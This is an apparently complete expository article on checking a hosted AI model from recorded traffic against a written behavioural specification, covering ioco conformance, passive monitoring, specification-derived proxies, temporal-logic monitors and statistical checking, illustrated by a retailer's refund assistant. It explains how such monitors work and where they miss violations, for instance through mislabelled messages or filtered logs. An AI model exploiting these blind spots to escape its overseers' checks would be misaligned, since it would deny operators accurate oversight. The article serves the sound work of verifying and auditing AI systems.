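# Checking a hosted AI model against a behavioural specification from observed traffic

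## What is being checked, and what ioco requires

Conformance checking compares a system's behaviour with a written specification of what the system may do. Engineers developed formal methods for it from the 1980s on, largely for communication protocols, where network equipment had to follow a published standard and the people checking it often could not look inside. Customers of a hosted AI model are in much the same position, because the model runs on a provider's machines and they can learn about its behaviour only from the requests they send and the responses they receive.

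Some companies that build products on AI models have good reason to check how the models behave. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the case as a warning to such companies. They also have rules specific to their products. The paper's examples are that nothing ships before payment is confirmed and that a human must authorise any transaction above $10,000. A list of such rules is a behavioural specification. It states which outputs the model may give after a particular history of inputs and outputs, or how often it may give them.

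Take an online retailer that uses a hosted model to answer customers who want their money back. The retailer records every message at its own end of the connection, and it has written three rules for this refund assistant:

1. The assistant never confirms a refund before the customer has given an order number.
2. Every refund request gets a decision, or a handover to a human, within three turns (a turn being one reply by the assistant).
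3. The assistant refuses at most 2% of valid requests.

The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade AI agents, has eight rules. For example, it must verify the customer's identity before acting on an order, confirm eligibility before moving money, and escalate when the customer is not eligible. The retailer's rules are simpler but more varied in kind. Rule 1 forbids an event, rule 2 sets a deadline, and rule 3 bounds a rate.

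### Who chooses the inputs, and what the observer can see

The easiest option for the retailer is to read its own records. This is passive checking, which means judging a system from traffic that arises anyway. As Cavalli, Higashino and Núñez define it in *A survey on formal active and passive testing*, the tester applies no stimulus, records the trace (the sequence of messages exchanged) and compares it with the specification or with some property to be tested. In active probing, the tester chooses the inputs. The retailer's staff might pose as a customer who pleads for an immediate refund and withholds the order number, a situation that real customers may seldom produce. Instrumentation means access to the provider's own system or software placed inside it, such as a log entry on the provider's server that identifies the model version behind each answer.

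Network engineers have long used the same distinction for measuring internet traffic. Morton (2016), in *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)*, defined it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. A passive method must not add, change or remove packets anywhere along the path, and it depends on traffic that would exist whether or not anyone measured it. Fioccola (2026), in *Active, Passive, and Hybrid*, keeps the distinction in a draft revision. Morton also has a hybrid category for methods that modify existing traffic. A retailer could easily fall into this category by appending an instruction to real customers' messages to see how the model reacted. The conversations would still be genuine, but the customers would no longer be choosing the whole input.

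Active methods, as Cavalli and colleagues point out, can disturb a running system, for example by resetting it after every test case. Passive checking avoids this, but the tester cannot choose the inputs, and the recording may begin when the system is in an unknown state. For a chat assistant, the unknown starting state is usually a minor problem because most conversations start afresh, but it matters more if the service carries memory from one conversation to the next.

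How much the observer can see is separate from who picks the inputs, and the terms for it are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, system prompts and tool-call records, and white-box access covers the weights and training data. The paper's standard grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model, as the retailer does. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" only for partial access to the model's own workings, such as its chain of thought or sampling probabilities. By that definition, the retailer has only black-box access, even with all its logs. An outside auditor who receives only the chat records has even less access, because black-box access in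 *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the ability to send queries.

Providers seldom offer more than this. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), end users and external auditors typically work after the fact from a fixed, user-facing interface, with no control over prompts, sampling or internal logging. AI firms have reason to be reluctant to offer more access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that outsiders can use even ordinary API access to extract training data or distil a frontier model into another.

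### States, labels and silence

A chat log and a rule need a common form before they can be compared. Formal testing theory uses the labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, one of which is the start, and labelled arrows between them. An observer sees the labels as they occur but not the states. Raw conversation has no labels, so a labeller (a program, a classifier or another language model) has to add them, for example by turning "where is my money??" into the event "refund request".

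The labels divide into inputs and outputs. Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, draws the line by control: the environment initiates inputs, which the system cannot refuse, and the system initiates outputs, which the environment cannot block. By convention a question mark follows the name of an input and an exclamation mark the name of an output. Rule 1 then becomes a system with five states:

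- **State 0**, no request yet. One arrow, *request?*, leads to state 1.
- **State 1**, a request but no order number. One arrow, *ask!* (the assistant asks for the number), leads to state 2.
- **State 2**, waiting for the customer. One arrow, *number?*, leads to state 3.
- **State 3**, number given. Three arrows, *confirm!*, *refuse!* and *handover!*, all lead to state 4.
- **State 4**, case closed. No arrows.

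State 1 is stricter than rule 1, which forbids only a premature confirmation. State 1 also rules out refusing the request, handing it over or making small talk before asking for the number. A literal translation of the rule would give state 1 an arrow for every output except *confirm!*. Anyone who translates a written rule into a transition system makes choices like this, and those choices affect which conversations pass.

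A trace is a sequence of labels along a path from the start. For a trace σ, *s* **after** σ is the set of states the system *s* may be in after σ has occurred. It is a set because two arrows with the same label can lead from one state to different states. Applying **out** to that set gives every output that at least one of its states can produce. After *request?*, the specification is in state 1, so **out** contains only *ask!*.

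State 2 has no output arrow because the assistant has asked its question and is waiting. Testing theory treats this silence as an output, called quiescence and written δ. Stokkink, Timmer and Stoelinga (2012), in *Talking quiescence*, explain the idea with a cash machine. After the machine has paid out, it should produce nothing until it receives further input, since paying twice would be an error. In the state just before paying out, silence would be an error. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) also mentions a technical reason for including δ, which is to exclude trivial implementations that never show any output. Under ioco, an implementation conforms if its outputs are a subset of those the specification allows. The empty set is a subset of every set, so without δ a system that never produced any output would pass.

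Testers cannot wait forever for an output, so in practice they choose a time-out *M* and record δ if none has arrived by then. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues, 2025) formalises this practice. It adds a single clock to a transition system, requires every real output to come before *M*, and proves that an implementation conforms under ioco exactly when its clocked version conforms under the corresponding timed relation. The requirement matters for a hosted model because its response times vary with load. If a retailer sets *M* at thirty seconds and an answer takes forty, it will record δ and then the answer. An output straight after δ contradicts the meaning of quiescence, as Stokkink and colleagues observe, so the record would describe something that no properly modelled system could do.

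### The ioco relation

The name ioco abbreviates input-output conformance, a relation that Tretmans developed in the 1990s. Let *s* be the specification and *i* the implementation, which here is the hosted model as the retailer meets it. Let Straces(*s*) be the suspension traces of *s*: its traces with δ added as a possible step wherever a state is quiescent. Then

*i* **ioco** *s* if and only if, for every σ in Straces(*s*), **out**(*i* **after** σ) ⊆ **out**(*s* **after** σ).

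*Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (Noroozi, Mousavi and Willemse, 2013) states the same condition in words, that after each trace in the specification, the implementation's outputs are among those the specification prescribes. For the refund assistant, the right-hand side of the inclusion looks like this.

| Trace so far (σ) | Outputs the specification allows |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | δ |
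| *request?* | *ask!* |
| *request? · ask!* | δ |
| *request? · ask! · number?* | *confirm!*, *refuse!*, *handover!* |
| *request? · ask! · number? · confirm!* | δ |

The table allows every step of a conversation with the trace *request? · ask! · number? · confirm!*, but not the second step of one with the trace *request? · confirm!*. The observed confirmation shows that **out**(*i* **after** *request?*) contains *confirm!*, but the specification allows only *ask!* there, so the inclusion fails. If the labeller read the messages correctly, that one conversation proves that the assistant does not conform.

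The well-behaved conversation establishes far less. The left-hand side of the inclusion contains every output the assistant could give after σ, and a conversation shows only one of them. Tretmans repeats the old maxim that testing can show the presence of errors, never their absence. A test-generation algorithm for ioco exists, and it is complete in the sense that some test could in theory detect any non-conforming behaviour, but a complete set of tests may be enormous. Bonifacio and Moura (2019), in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems*, show that a checker who can read the implementation's internal structure can decide conformance in polynomial time. For a tester without that access, the size of a complete suite grows in the worst case at least as fast as 1.61 to the power *m*, where *m* is the number of states in the largest implementation the suite has to cover.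 At *m* = 100 that expression is already above 10²⁰. This bound applies to active testing; a passive observer cannot run the suite at all and must rely on customers happening to supply the inputs.

Because the relation is an inclusion, an assistant may also do less than the specification allows. An assistant that hands over every case once it has the order number conforms, and so does one that refuses everybody.

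Gaps in the specification are more dangerous. State 2 has no arrow for a second *request?*. Suppose a customer answers the assistant's question by repeating the request, and the assistant confirms. This breaks rule 1 as the retailer wrote it but does not violate ioco, because *request? · ask! · request?* is not a trace of the specification and ioco places no condition on what follows it. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* makes the general point that an implementation may respond to unspecified inputs with arbitrary outputs. Adding an arrow labelled *request?* from state 2 back to state 1 closes the gap, but someone has to anticipate the repeated request.

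### What the theory assumes about the system

A hosted model is a physical service, so a mathematical relation cannot apply to it directly. Testing theory therefore assumes that some transition system adequately describes the implementation's behaviour, even though nobody knows which one. This assumption is called the testing hypothesis.

The hypothesis is easy to grant for a model that stays fixed. Alamdari and colleagues write a black-box model as a function *M* that produces each output from the full history so far, *o*ₜ = *M*(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ contains all earlier inputs and outputs together with the current input. If every possible history counts as a state, any such model is a transition system of some kind. But two conversations that differ by a word are then in different states, and good behaviour in one implies nothing about the other. To vouch for conversations it has not seen,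 the retailer must also assume that the model behaves alike across all wordings that share a label. Catching a violation does not require this assumption. The retailer must also assume that the provider did not replace the model partway through the recording.

The other assumption is that the implementation accepts every input in every state. Noroozi and colleagues stress that this applies only to implementations and that specifications may leave inputs out, which allows partial specifications like the one for rule 1. A chat service comes close to meeting this assumption, since customers can type anything at any time. When the service rejects a message because it is too long or arrives too soon after the last one, it normally returns an error. Tretmans describes this pattern as accepting the input and then explicitly signalling refusal, so the case fits the theory as long as the error message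 has its own output label.

### Deadlines, rates and sampled answers

Rule 2 fits the framework even though basic transition systems have no clock, because it counts replies rather than minutes and the count can be stored in the state. After two replies without a decision, the specification allows only *confirm!*, *refuse!* or *handover!* as the next reply. Combined with rule 1, this means that a customer who never provides an order number must get a refusal or a handover by the third reply. Chat assistants rarely fall silent, so they are more likely to miss the deadline by asking one clarifying question too many, which appears in the trace as a forbidden output. Quiescence (δ) mainly catches outages and dropped connections.

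The definition of ioco cannot express rule 3. Because the assistant may occasionally refuse a valid request, *refuse!* must be an allowed output in any single conversation, so an assistant that refuses every valid request also conforms. The 2% figure is a rate over many conversations, which probabilistic versions of conformance can express.

The same gap affects rule 1, because a language model samples its answers. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece of text and usually draws one at random, so an unchanged model may answer the same request with *ask!* one time and *confirm!* the next. (The notation *M*(*h*ₜ) does not show this, since a function returns one value for each history.) A transition system can represent the choice as several output arrows leaving one state. In an example from Noroozi and colleagues, a faulty vending machine takes a coin and then delivers tea,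 refunds the money or does nothing. But the arrows have no probabilities attached. The output *confirm!* belongs to **out**(*i* **after** *request?*) whether the assistant confirms too early once in ten thousand requests or once in two. The assistant fails ioco in both cases, although a retailer would surely want to tell them apart.

Researchers disagree about what an observer can conclude from a record of requests and responses. Some hold that the observer can check the traces directly, with a monitor or proxy built from an ioco-style specification. Others reply that a system with random outputs can conform only statistically, so the observer should estimate how often it breaks a rule, or compare the probabilities of its traces with those the specification permits. Still others want evidence from the provider. They argue that black-box checks establish conformance only on the paths someone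 has exercised, a limit that *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises. They add that a provider could instead give an auditor a cryptographic proof about how it computed a response, as in the scheme of *IMMACULATE* (2026).

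## The case for checking traces directly

Engineers who run telephone and data networks often have to judge equipment from a recording that begins when the equipment is already running. Xu, Ural and Zhang, in *Improving Efficiency of Passive Testing*, describe a method for this that Lee and colleagues published in 1997. The specification is a finite-state machine, a transition system with a finite number of states in which each transition is labelled with an input and the resulting output. The checker begins by assuming that the implementation could be in any state of the specification. It reads the record one input-output pair at a time, discards the states that could not have produced the pair, and follows the matching transitions from the others to their next states. If no states remain, the implementation is faulty; otherwise, the record so far is not enough to decide, and the checker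 keeps reading.

The five-state specification of rule 1 shows how this works when the starting state is unknown. Each step here has one label rather than a pair, and the specification includes the extra arrow from state 2 back to state 1 for a repeated request. Suppose an auditor receives a fragment from the middle of a conversation.

| Next event in the fragment | States still possible |
|---|---|
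| none yet | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| δ | 0, 2, 4 |
| *request?* | 1 |
| *ask!* | 2 |
| *confirm!* | none |

The opening silence rules out states 1 and 3, where the assistant owes a reply. The request then rules out state 4, which has no arrow for it, and moves both 0 and 2 to state 1. The assistant's request for the order number leaves only state 2, which has no arrow for a confirmation. The auditor never learns how the conversation began, but the fragment is unacceptable after any possible beginning.

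If a fragment instead opens with *confirm!*, the record is undecided, even if the customer never gave a number. State 3 has an arrow for *confirm!*, so state 4 remains possible.

The method takes little computation. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, checking a correct record of 1,200 pairs from a 30-state machine took about 1,232 comparisons on average, barely more than one per pair, because the first few events eliminate nearly all the candidates. Their own variant, which tests one starting state at a time and stops at the first that fits, averaged about 1,215.

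Some faults take longer to show. In *Network Protocol System Passive Testing for Fault Management*, Alcalde, Cavalli and colleagues distinguish output errors, in which the system gives the wrong answer, from transfer errors, in which it gives the right answer but ends up in the wrong state. An assistant that asks for the order number and then carries on as if it had received one has made a transfer error. Earlier algorithms for specifications with variables read the trace forwards and missed some of these errors. Alcalde and colleagues read it backwards to find the configurations in which it could have started. They then work back to before the recording began, looking for a history that the specification allows and that leads to one of those configurations. If there is none, the trace is faulty.

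### Which rules survive a late start

The effect of starting to record late depends on the rule. Jagadeesan and Viswanathan (2005), in *Passive Mid-Stream Monitoring of Real-Time Properties*, prove that a system rejected on the basis of a fragment is definitely faulty, but an accepted system may be faulty too. Their example is a rule that the first event must occur within a fixed time of start-up. An observer who arrives late can never catch a violation, because the first event may have occurred before recording began.

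Jagadeesan and Viswanathan also work out exactly which rules avoid this problem. If a trace is acceptable under such a rule, every beginning and every ending of it must be acceptable too. A violation in the fragment is then a violation whatever came before it, so the checker can treat the fragment as a complete recording. They applied the theory to software that monitored message delays between processors in a Lucent telephone switch, and found that most of the properties of interest had the required form.

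Rule 2 also has this property, because no earlier message can put right a fragment in which a refund request is followed by three replies without a decision or a handover. Rule 1 does not have it, because the trace *number? · confirm!* is acceptable but its ending, *confirm!*, is not acceptable on its own. An auditor who sees only the ending therefore cannot tell a violation from a normal refund. The five-state specification caught the faulty fragment above only because it is stricter than rule 1 and requires the assistant to ask for a number after every request. Under rule 1 as the retailer wrote it, that fragment could be acceptable, since the customer might have given the number before the recording began.

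The difficulty does not arise for many hosted models, because they keep nothing between requests. The retailer's software sends the entire conversation again with each new customer message, and the model answers from that text, as in the function *M*(*h*ₜ) of Alamdari and colleagues. When the request contains this history, the monitor can start in state 0 with certainty. Even an auditor who captures only the last request of a conversation has the whole trace up to that point.

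Stored memory brings the problem back. Suppose a customer gives an order number on Monday, the provider's service stores it, and on Tuesday the customer opens a new chat and gets an immediate refund confirmation. A monitor that starts Tuesday's conversation in state 0 will report a violation that did not happen. A monitor for rule 1 as the retailer wrote it could avoid this false alarm by allowing for a number given in an earlier chat, but it would also miss an assistant that confirms refunds with no number at all. The retailer can avoid both errors by joining each customer's conversations into one trace, provided that it recorded all of them and that the service stores nothing from anywhere else.

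### A specification that acts as a proxy

The methods so far assume that a trace is already available. Salva and Cao (2014), in *A Model-Based Testing Approach Combining Passive Conformance Testing and Runtime Verification*, address the problem of obtaining one. They wanted to check web services on a cloud platform whose owner restricts access and decides where each service runs, so testers cannot install a tool to capture the traffic. However, they could configure the services to send their messages through a proxy, a program that receives each message and passes it on. Salva and Cao generate this proxy from the specification, so it also checks the messages it relays.

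The construction takes four steps.

1. Add a δ loop to every state in which the specification allows no output, so that permitted silence becomes an event like any other.
2. Mirror the specification by swapping inputs and outputs. The tester sits on the other side of the conversation: it sends what the system receives and receives what the system sends.
3. Add a location called Fail. From each state, draw an arrow to Fail for every output, and for silence, that the specification does not allow there. The result is the canonical tester.
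4. Double every arrow that does not lead to Fail. The first half receives an event and the second half forwards it to its addressee, with a location between them that belongs to this pair alone. Arrows to Fail stay single.

In the refund assistant's canonical tester, state 1 has one arrow for receiving *ask*, which leads to state 2. Its arrows for *confirm*, *refuse*, *handover* and δ all lead to Fail. When a customer requests a refund, the proxy receives the message, forwards it to the model and moves to state 1. If the model answers with a confirmation, the proxy receives it and moves to Fail. Because this arrow is single, the proxy has no instruction to forward the confirmation, so the customer does not see it.

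Doubling the arrows means that every forwarded message occurs twice in the proxy's own trace. Salva and Cao therefore add a variable that marks the steps belonging to the canonical tester, and read off only those. Call a trace obtained in this way a failing trace if it ends in Fail. Their proposition then says that

An implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* under **ioco** if and only if no suspension trace of *i* is the mirror image of a failing trace of the proxy built from *s*.

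The reason is step 3. A trace reaches Fail exactly when it is a trace the specification describes followed by one output or silence that the specification does not allow next, which is what ioco forbids. The proposition requires a deterministic specification, in which a trace never leads to two different states, but standard techniques can make many other specifications deterministic. The implementation need not be deterministic and may answer the same request differently each time.

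Salva and Cao also let the tester add separate safety properties, each written as a small machine called an observer with its own "violate" locations. Running an observer alongside the canonical tester shows which failures also break a safety property. If the retailer writes rule 1 as an observer and runs it beside the stricter five-state specification, a hasty refusal reaches only Fail, while a premature confirmation reaches both Fail and "violate". The retailer can then treat the first as a matter of style and the second as a breach. A trace that reaches "violate" but not Fail points to a mistake in the specification, which permits something the rule prohibits.

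Salva and Cao tested the method on a bookselling service they built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with five safety properties and up to twenty simultaneous clients. A component at the entrance used identifiers in the messages to send each one to the right copy of the monitor. In a chat service, a conversation number would serve this purpose. With twenty clients, an ordinary proxy took 102 milliseconds per message. Theirs took 118 when it forwarded messages before checking them, and 395 when it checked each message before forwarding it. Either delay would hardly matter for a chat assistant that takes several seconds to answer.

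The choice between the two modes affects more than speed. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes points where a monitor only observes an operation from points where it can hold the operation back until the check is complete. Only a monitor that can hold operations back can prevent a violation. But a proxy that withholds the assistant's message is no longer checking passively, because it changes the rest of the conversation. A retailer should forward messages first and check them later if it wants to know how the model behaves when left alone, but check before forwarding if it mainly wants to avoid paying out wrongly.

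A retailer is better placed to do this than Salva and Cao were, because its own server already sits between its customers and the provider, so it can add a proxy without anyone's permission. However, Salva and Cao worked with web services, which exchange typed messages, so a proxy can recognise an order confirmation by its name. A chat assistant produces sentences, which a labeller must turn into events before the proxy can follow its state transitions.

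### Deciding that the assistant is silent

The proxy must also detect δ, which it can do only by waiting. Salva and Cao set their time-out at ten seconds, having noted that web connections usually time out after between 3 and 100 seconds. Their monitor stops following a conversation after ten time-outs. That suits a bookselling service, but if a chat customer spent two minutes looking for an order number, the monitor would stop following the conversation before the customer replied.

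The theory does not determine how long to wait. In 2025, Brandán Briones and colleagues proved that ordinary ioco and its timed version are equivalent for every time-out *M* greater than zero. They also showed that generating tests first and adding the clock afterwards gives the same tests and verdicts as adding the clock first. A modeller can therefore write the specification without mentioning time. But whether a particular service always answers before *M* is an empirical question. Brandán Briones and colleagues advise practitioners to use whatever works best in their domain, and leave inferring *M* automatically from observed traces to future work. A retailer could start by measuring response times over a few busy weeks and setting *M* well above the slowest.

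One time-out may not be enough. Suppose the refund assistant both writes to the customer, normally within thirty seconds, and sends instructions to a payment system, which may take five minutes. *Quiescence in Concert* (Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold, 2026) explains why no single value of *M* suits such a system. If *M* is thirty seconds, the monitor can declare the payment channel silent while an instruction is still on its way, and it may accept an implementation that the specification rejects. If *M* is five minutes, the verdicts are sound, but the monitor takes five minutes to detect that the chat has gone quiet. Any value in between has both faults. Whatever the value, a single δ cannot show which channel fell silent.

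Brandán Briones and colleagues give each output channel *k* its own clock, time-out *M*ₖ and silence δₖ. An output resets only its own channel's clock, since a chat message is no evidence that the payment system is active. An input resets all the clocks. As a result, some traces can be written down but never observed. If the five-minute silence has occurred on the payment channel, the thirty-second time-out on the chat channel must have expired long before, so no tester could see the payment silence followed directly by a prompt chat reply. The researchers exclude such traces and prove the same equivalence between the timed and untimed relations as before for the rest.

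They also prove that adding clocks to two components and then combining them gives the same system as combining the components first and then adding the clocks. In their example, a modeller can separately specify a cash machine's display, with a time-out of one unit, and its dispenser, with a time-out of five. The theorem assumes that both components react to the same inputs and that neither takes the other's output as an input. A refund assistant may well break the second condition, because the payment system often acts on an instruction that the model wrote. The retailer can still treat the whole assistant as one system with two channels, but it cannot rely on the theorem to assemble that system from separately checked parts.

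Many chat services stream a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so silence can mean that the model has not started, that it has paused, that the connection has failed partway through, or that the answer is complete. If the specification treats the whole reply as one output and a long answer takes more than *M*, the monitor will record δ while text is still arriving. If every piece counts as an output, each one resets the clock, so the monitor detects a stalled connection quickly but does not limit how long the whole answer takes, even if it continues slowly for an hour.

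Two channels could handle this, one carrying the pieces with a short time-out and the other carrying an end-of-reply marker with a long one. A stall would then appear as silence on the first channel, and an endless reply as silence on the second. The retailer still has to decide what a broken-off reply means. "Your refund has been" could begin a confirmation or a refusal, and the customer may have read it either way.

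### Rules as formulas

Writing a transition system is laborious because it must describe everything the assistant may do. A retailer with three rules may prefer to write only the rules. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that runtime verification, the branch of formal methods that checks executions against such rules, suits language models because it treats them as opaque. A monitor can check the model's observable behaviour even though nobody can verify its internal reasoning.

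Alamdari and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ○ for "at the next step" and U for "until". Let a step be one customer message together with the assistant's reply, and let *decision* stand for a confirmation, a refusal or a handover. Rules 1 and 2 become:

- Rule 1: (¬*confirm* U *number*) ∨ □¬*confirm*
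- Rule 2: □(*request* → (*decision* ∨ ○(*decision* ∨ ○*decision*)))

The first formula holds if the assistant does not confirm until the customer has given a number, or never confirms at all. The second holds if every request gets a decision in the same step or either of the next two, a window of three replies.

The logic defines truth over infinite sequences, but a conversation so far is finite. Alamdari and colleagues therefore adopt a semantics with three verdicts. A rule is violated if every possible continuation of the trace breaks it, and satisfied if every possible continuation complies with it. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

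To compute these verdicts, their monitor uses a technique called formula progression. After each step it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the conversation still has to fulfil. A plain proposition such as *confirm* becomes True or False, depending on whether it held in the step. ○φ becomes φ, because the next step is about to arrive. □φ becomes the progressed form of φ, together with □φ for the future. φ U ψ becomes True if ψ held in the step. If only φ held, it stays as it was, and if neither held, it becomes False. (This is the simple case, in which φ and ψ contain no temporal operators of their own.)

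Take a conversation in which the customer cannot find the order number.

| Step | What happens | What remains of rule 1 | What remains of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer requests a refund; the assistant asks for the number | unchanged | (*decision* ∨ ○*decision*) ∧ rule 2 |
| 2 | The customer cannot find it; the assistant suggests looking in old emails | unchanged | *decision* ∧ rule 2 |
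| 3 | The customer says it is urgent; the assistant confirms the refund | False | rule 2 |

In step 1, *request* is true and *decision* is false. Inside the □, rule 2 therefore loses its first option, a decision in the current step, and the rest loses one ○. The assistant must now decide in one of the next two steps, and rule 2 still applies to any later requests. After step 2, the assistant must decide in its next reply. If the customer had repeated the request in step 2, that request would have had its own deadline, and the first deadline would still have applied.

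The third reply meets the deadline but breaks rule 1. It confirms before the customer has given a number, so ¬*confirm* U *number* and □¬*confirm* both become False, which makes rule 1 False. The verdict is "violated", and no later message can change it. A refusal or a handover in step 3 would have satisfied both rules.

Once the customer gives an order number, rule 1 becomes True and the monitor can stop checking it. This leaves a gap, because a number for one order then permits confirmations for any other order in the same conversation. Rule 2, by contrast, is never satisfied while the conversation can continue, because the customer may always make another request.

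Without its deadline, rule 2 could not be violated either, because "Every request eventually gets a decision" is compatible with any finite log, however long the customer has waited. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that call software tools. Its system checks each proposed call before it runs and blocks it only if it definitely breaks a rule. The system leaves the "eventually" rules until the run has ended, then counts any unmet obligation as a violation. A chat has no natural end, since the customer may come back tomorrow, so a retailer does better to write a deadline into the rule.

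### What the monitor guarantees

Alamdari and colleagues call their algorithm TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. At each step, it passes the conversation so far to the labeller and uses the returned labels to progress the formula. It then reports the verdict as violated if the formula has become False, satisfied if it has become True, and undecided otherwise. Whenever the formula changes, TRAC stores the step number, the messages, the labels and the new formula. These entries form a witness, which a retailer could send to the provider as evidence of where the assistant went wrong. The same program can monitor live traffic or audit a past conversation by reading its log from the beginning.

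Progression keeps the rules separate, whereas a more common design compiles them all into a single automaton. Keeping them separate lets the monitor identify which rule the assistant broke, and lets the retailer add a fourth rule without rebuilding the other three. The remaining formula is also readable. After step 2 in the example, a supervisor can see from it that the assistant must give this customer a decision now.

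The soundness theorem guarantees that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant label that applies and no label that does not. A violation verdict then means that no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the formula, and a satisfaction verdict means that no continuation can violate it.

The condition matters because a single wrong label can settle a verdict permanently. Suppose the labeller mistakes a telephone number for an order number. Rule 1 becomes True, and TRAC will pass every confirmation for the rest of the conversation. If the labeller instead reads "I can confirm that I've received your message" as a confirmed refund, TRAC will report a violation that never happened. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that returns to the original formula after each definite verdict, so it can continue monitoring after an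 error and count repeated violations. In their experiments, TRAC with a language model as its labeller found violations more reliably than language models that judged the logs directly, but the theorem covers only perfect labelling.

Even with perfect labels, TRAC may report undecided when the outcome is already settled. Suppose a retailer carelessly requires both that the assistant never hands a case over and that it eventually does (□¬*handover* ∧ ◇*handover*). No conversation can satisfy both rules, but progression returns the same formula after every step without a handover, so TRAC keeps reporting undecided. Bauer and Falcone, quoted by Alamdari and colleagues, consider such cases rare in real specifications. For someone who intends to accuse a provider, the error delays a correct accusation but never produces a false one.

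Even with a perfect labeller, a monitor can fail if the record is missing something the rule depends on. Ferrando's *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* shows that a monitor can return the correct answer in every case if and only if any two executions that look the same to it have the same correct answer. Suppose the retailer deletes order numbers, for privacy, from the logs it passes to an auditor. A conversation in which the customer gave a number may then look like one in which the customer did not, and no monitor can apply rule 1. Replacing each number with the words "order number" would protect the customer equally well and keep the rule checkable.

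Deleting whole messages is risky because some rules count them. Ferrando warns that when a monitor measures a time limit in events, filtering out some of them can make an old event appear recent. If the retailer removes small talk from its logs to save space, an assistant that spent two replies on small talk and decided on the fourth will appear to have decided on the second, and Rule 2 will seem to hold in a conversation that broke it.

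### Refuting conformance and establishing it

Like ioco, all these methods can refute conformance from a log but cannot establish it. Salva and Cao's proposition is an equivalence, but it concerns every trace the implementation could produce, and a log contains only the traces it did produce. Their verdicts for observed traffic are therefore non-conformance, violation of a safety property, or both, with no verdict for a pass.

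Even a much larger log would leave some of the required behaviour unobserved. With the arrow from state 2 back to state 1, the specification of rule 1 has infinitely many traces, because a customer may repeat the request any number of times. ioco requires the assistant to ask for the number after each repetition. If no customer in a million conversations repeated the request more than six times, the log contains no evidence of how the assistant responds to a seventh repetition, and enough repetitions may cause it to stop asking for the number.

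The results that sound most like a guarantee of good behaviour have the same limit. For the rules that Jagadeesan and Viswanathan classify as fully testable from fragments, a system is correct exactly when no fragment of its behaviour, recorded or not, would ever be rejected. When TRAC reports that rule 1 is satisfied, that conversation can no longer break the rule, but the next customer's conversation still might.

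Defenders of direct checking can accept all this, because customers of a hosted model often just need evidence that the model broke its specification. A retailer that wants the provider to fix a fault, or wants its money back, needs only one correctly labelled conversation in which the assistant confirmed a refund before the customer gave an order number. It does not have to show how often the fault occurs or how the model works inside.

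## The case for statistical conformance

A retailer that observes the refund assistant giving a premature confirmation has proved that this reply has a probability greater than zero. For most language models, this can be known without a log, because the softmax function in the last step of the network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) some probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. From this, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that, whatever text fills such a model's context window (the stretch of text it can take into account), the model has a positive probability of producing any other text of that length next.

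Some of those texts are premature refund confirmations, so even a careful model fails rule 1 under ioco. Providers often discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some replies impossible. But an outsider cannot see where the cut-off is, so they cannot tell an impossible reply from a very rare one.

If every model fails a "never" rule, the specification needs to limit how often the rule may be broken. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use "guarantee" for AI agents to mean a bound on a probability, not a proof. They cite a definition in which a contract holds with probability at least *p*, with confidence 1 − *δ*, over windows of *k* steps. (This *δ* is a margin of doubt and is unrelated to quiescence.) The retailer might restate rule 1 with *p* = 0.9999, *δ* = 0.05 and *k* = 10.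 It would then want to be 95% confident that at least 9,999 in 10,000 ten-step windows contain no premature confirmation.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They note that the randomness of language models violates classical assumptions of formal methods, and their definition of a safety property allows formulas in a probabilistic temporal logic as well as in ordinary temporal logics.

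### Counting traces from a system nobody can restart

The statistical tools are much older than language models. An early method by Younes and Simmons generates new runs of a system, from any state the checker chooses, until the risk of a wrong answer falls below a set bound. In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) pointed out that many deployed systems cannot be run this way. For example, nobody can put a working network of several thousand routers into a chosen state to see what happens next. The paper therefore assumes that the checker has only a fixed set of recorded traces from a black box it can observe but not control. The same assumptions fit a retailer checking a hosted model from last month's chat logs.

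The properties they check have the form P≥*p*(ψ), which means that the probability that a run satisfies ψ is at least *p*. ψ is a condition that can be checked on a long enough finite trace, such as reaching a goal within a time limit. Rule 2 takes this form if the retailer relaxes it to "at least 95% of refund requests get a decision within three replies".

For a property like this, the algorithm is short:

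1. Take the *n* recorded traces and count the number *d* that satisfy ψ.
2. If *d*/*n* is at least *p*, answer "holds". Then calculate how likely *d* or more successes would be if the true probability were only just below *p*.
3. If *d*/*n* is less than *p*, answer "does not hold". Then calculate how likely *d* or fewer successes would be if the true probability were exactly *p*.

The likelihood from step 2 or 3 is the p-value. A small p-value means the sample would be surprising if the answer were wrong. It is not the probability that the answer is wrong, which also depends on how plausible each answer was before anyone looked at the traces.

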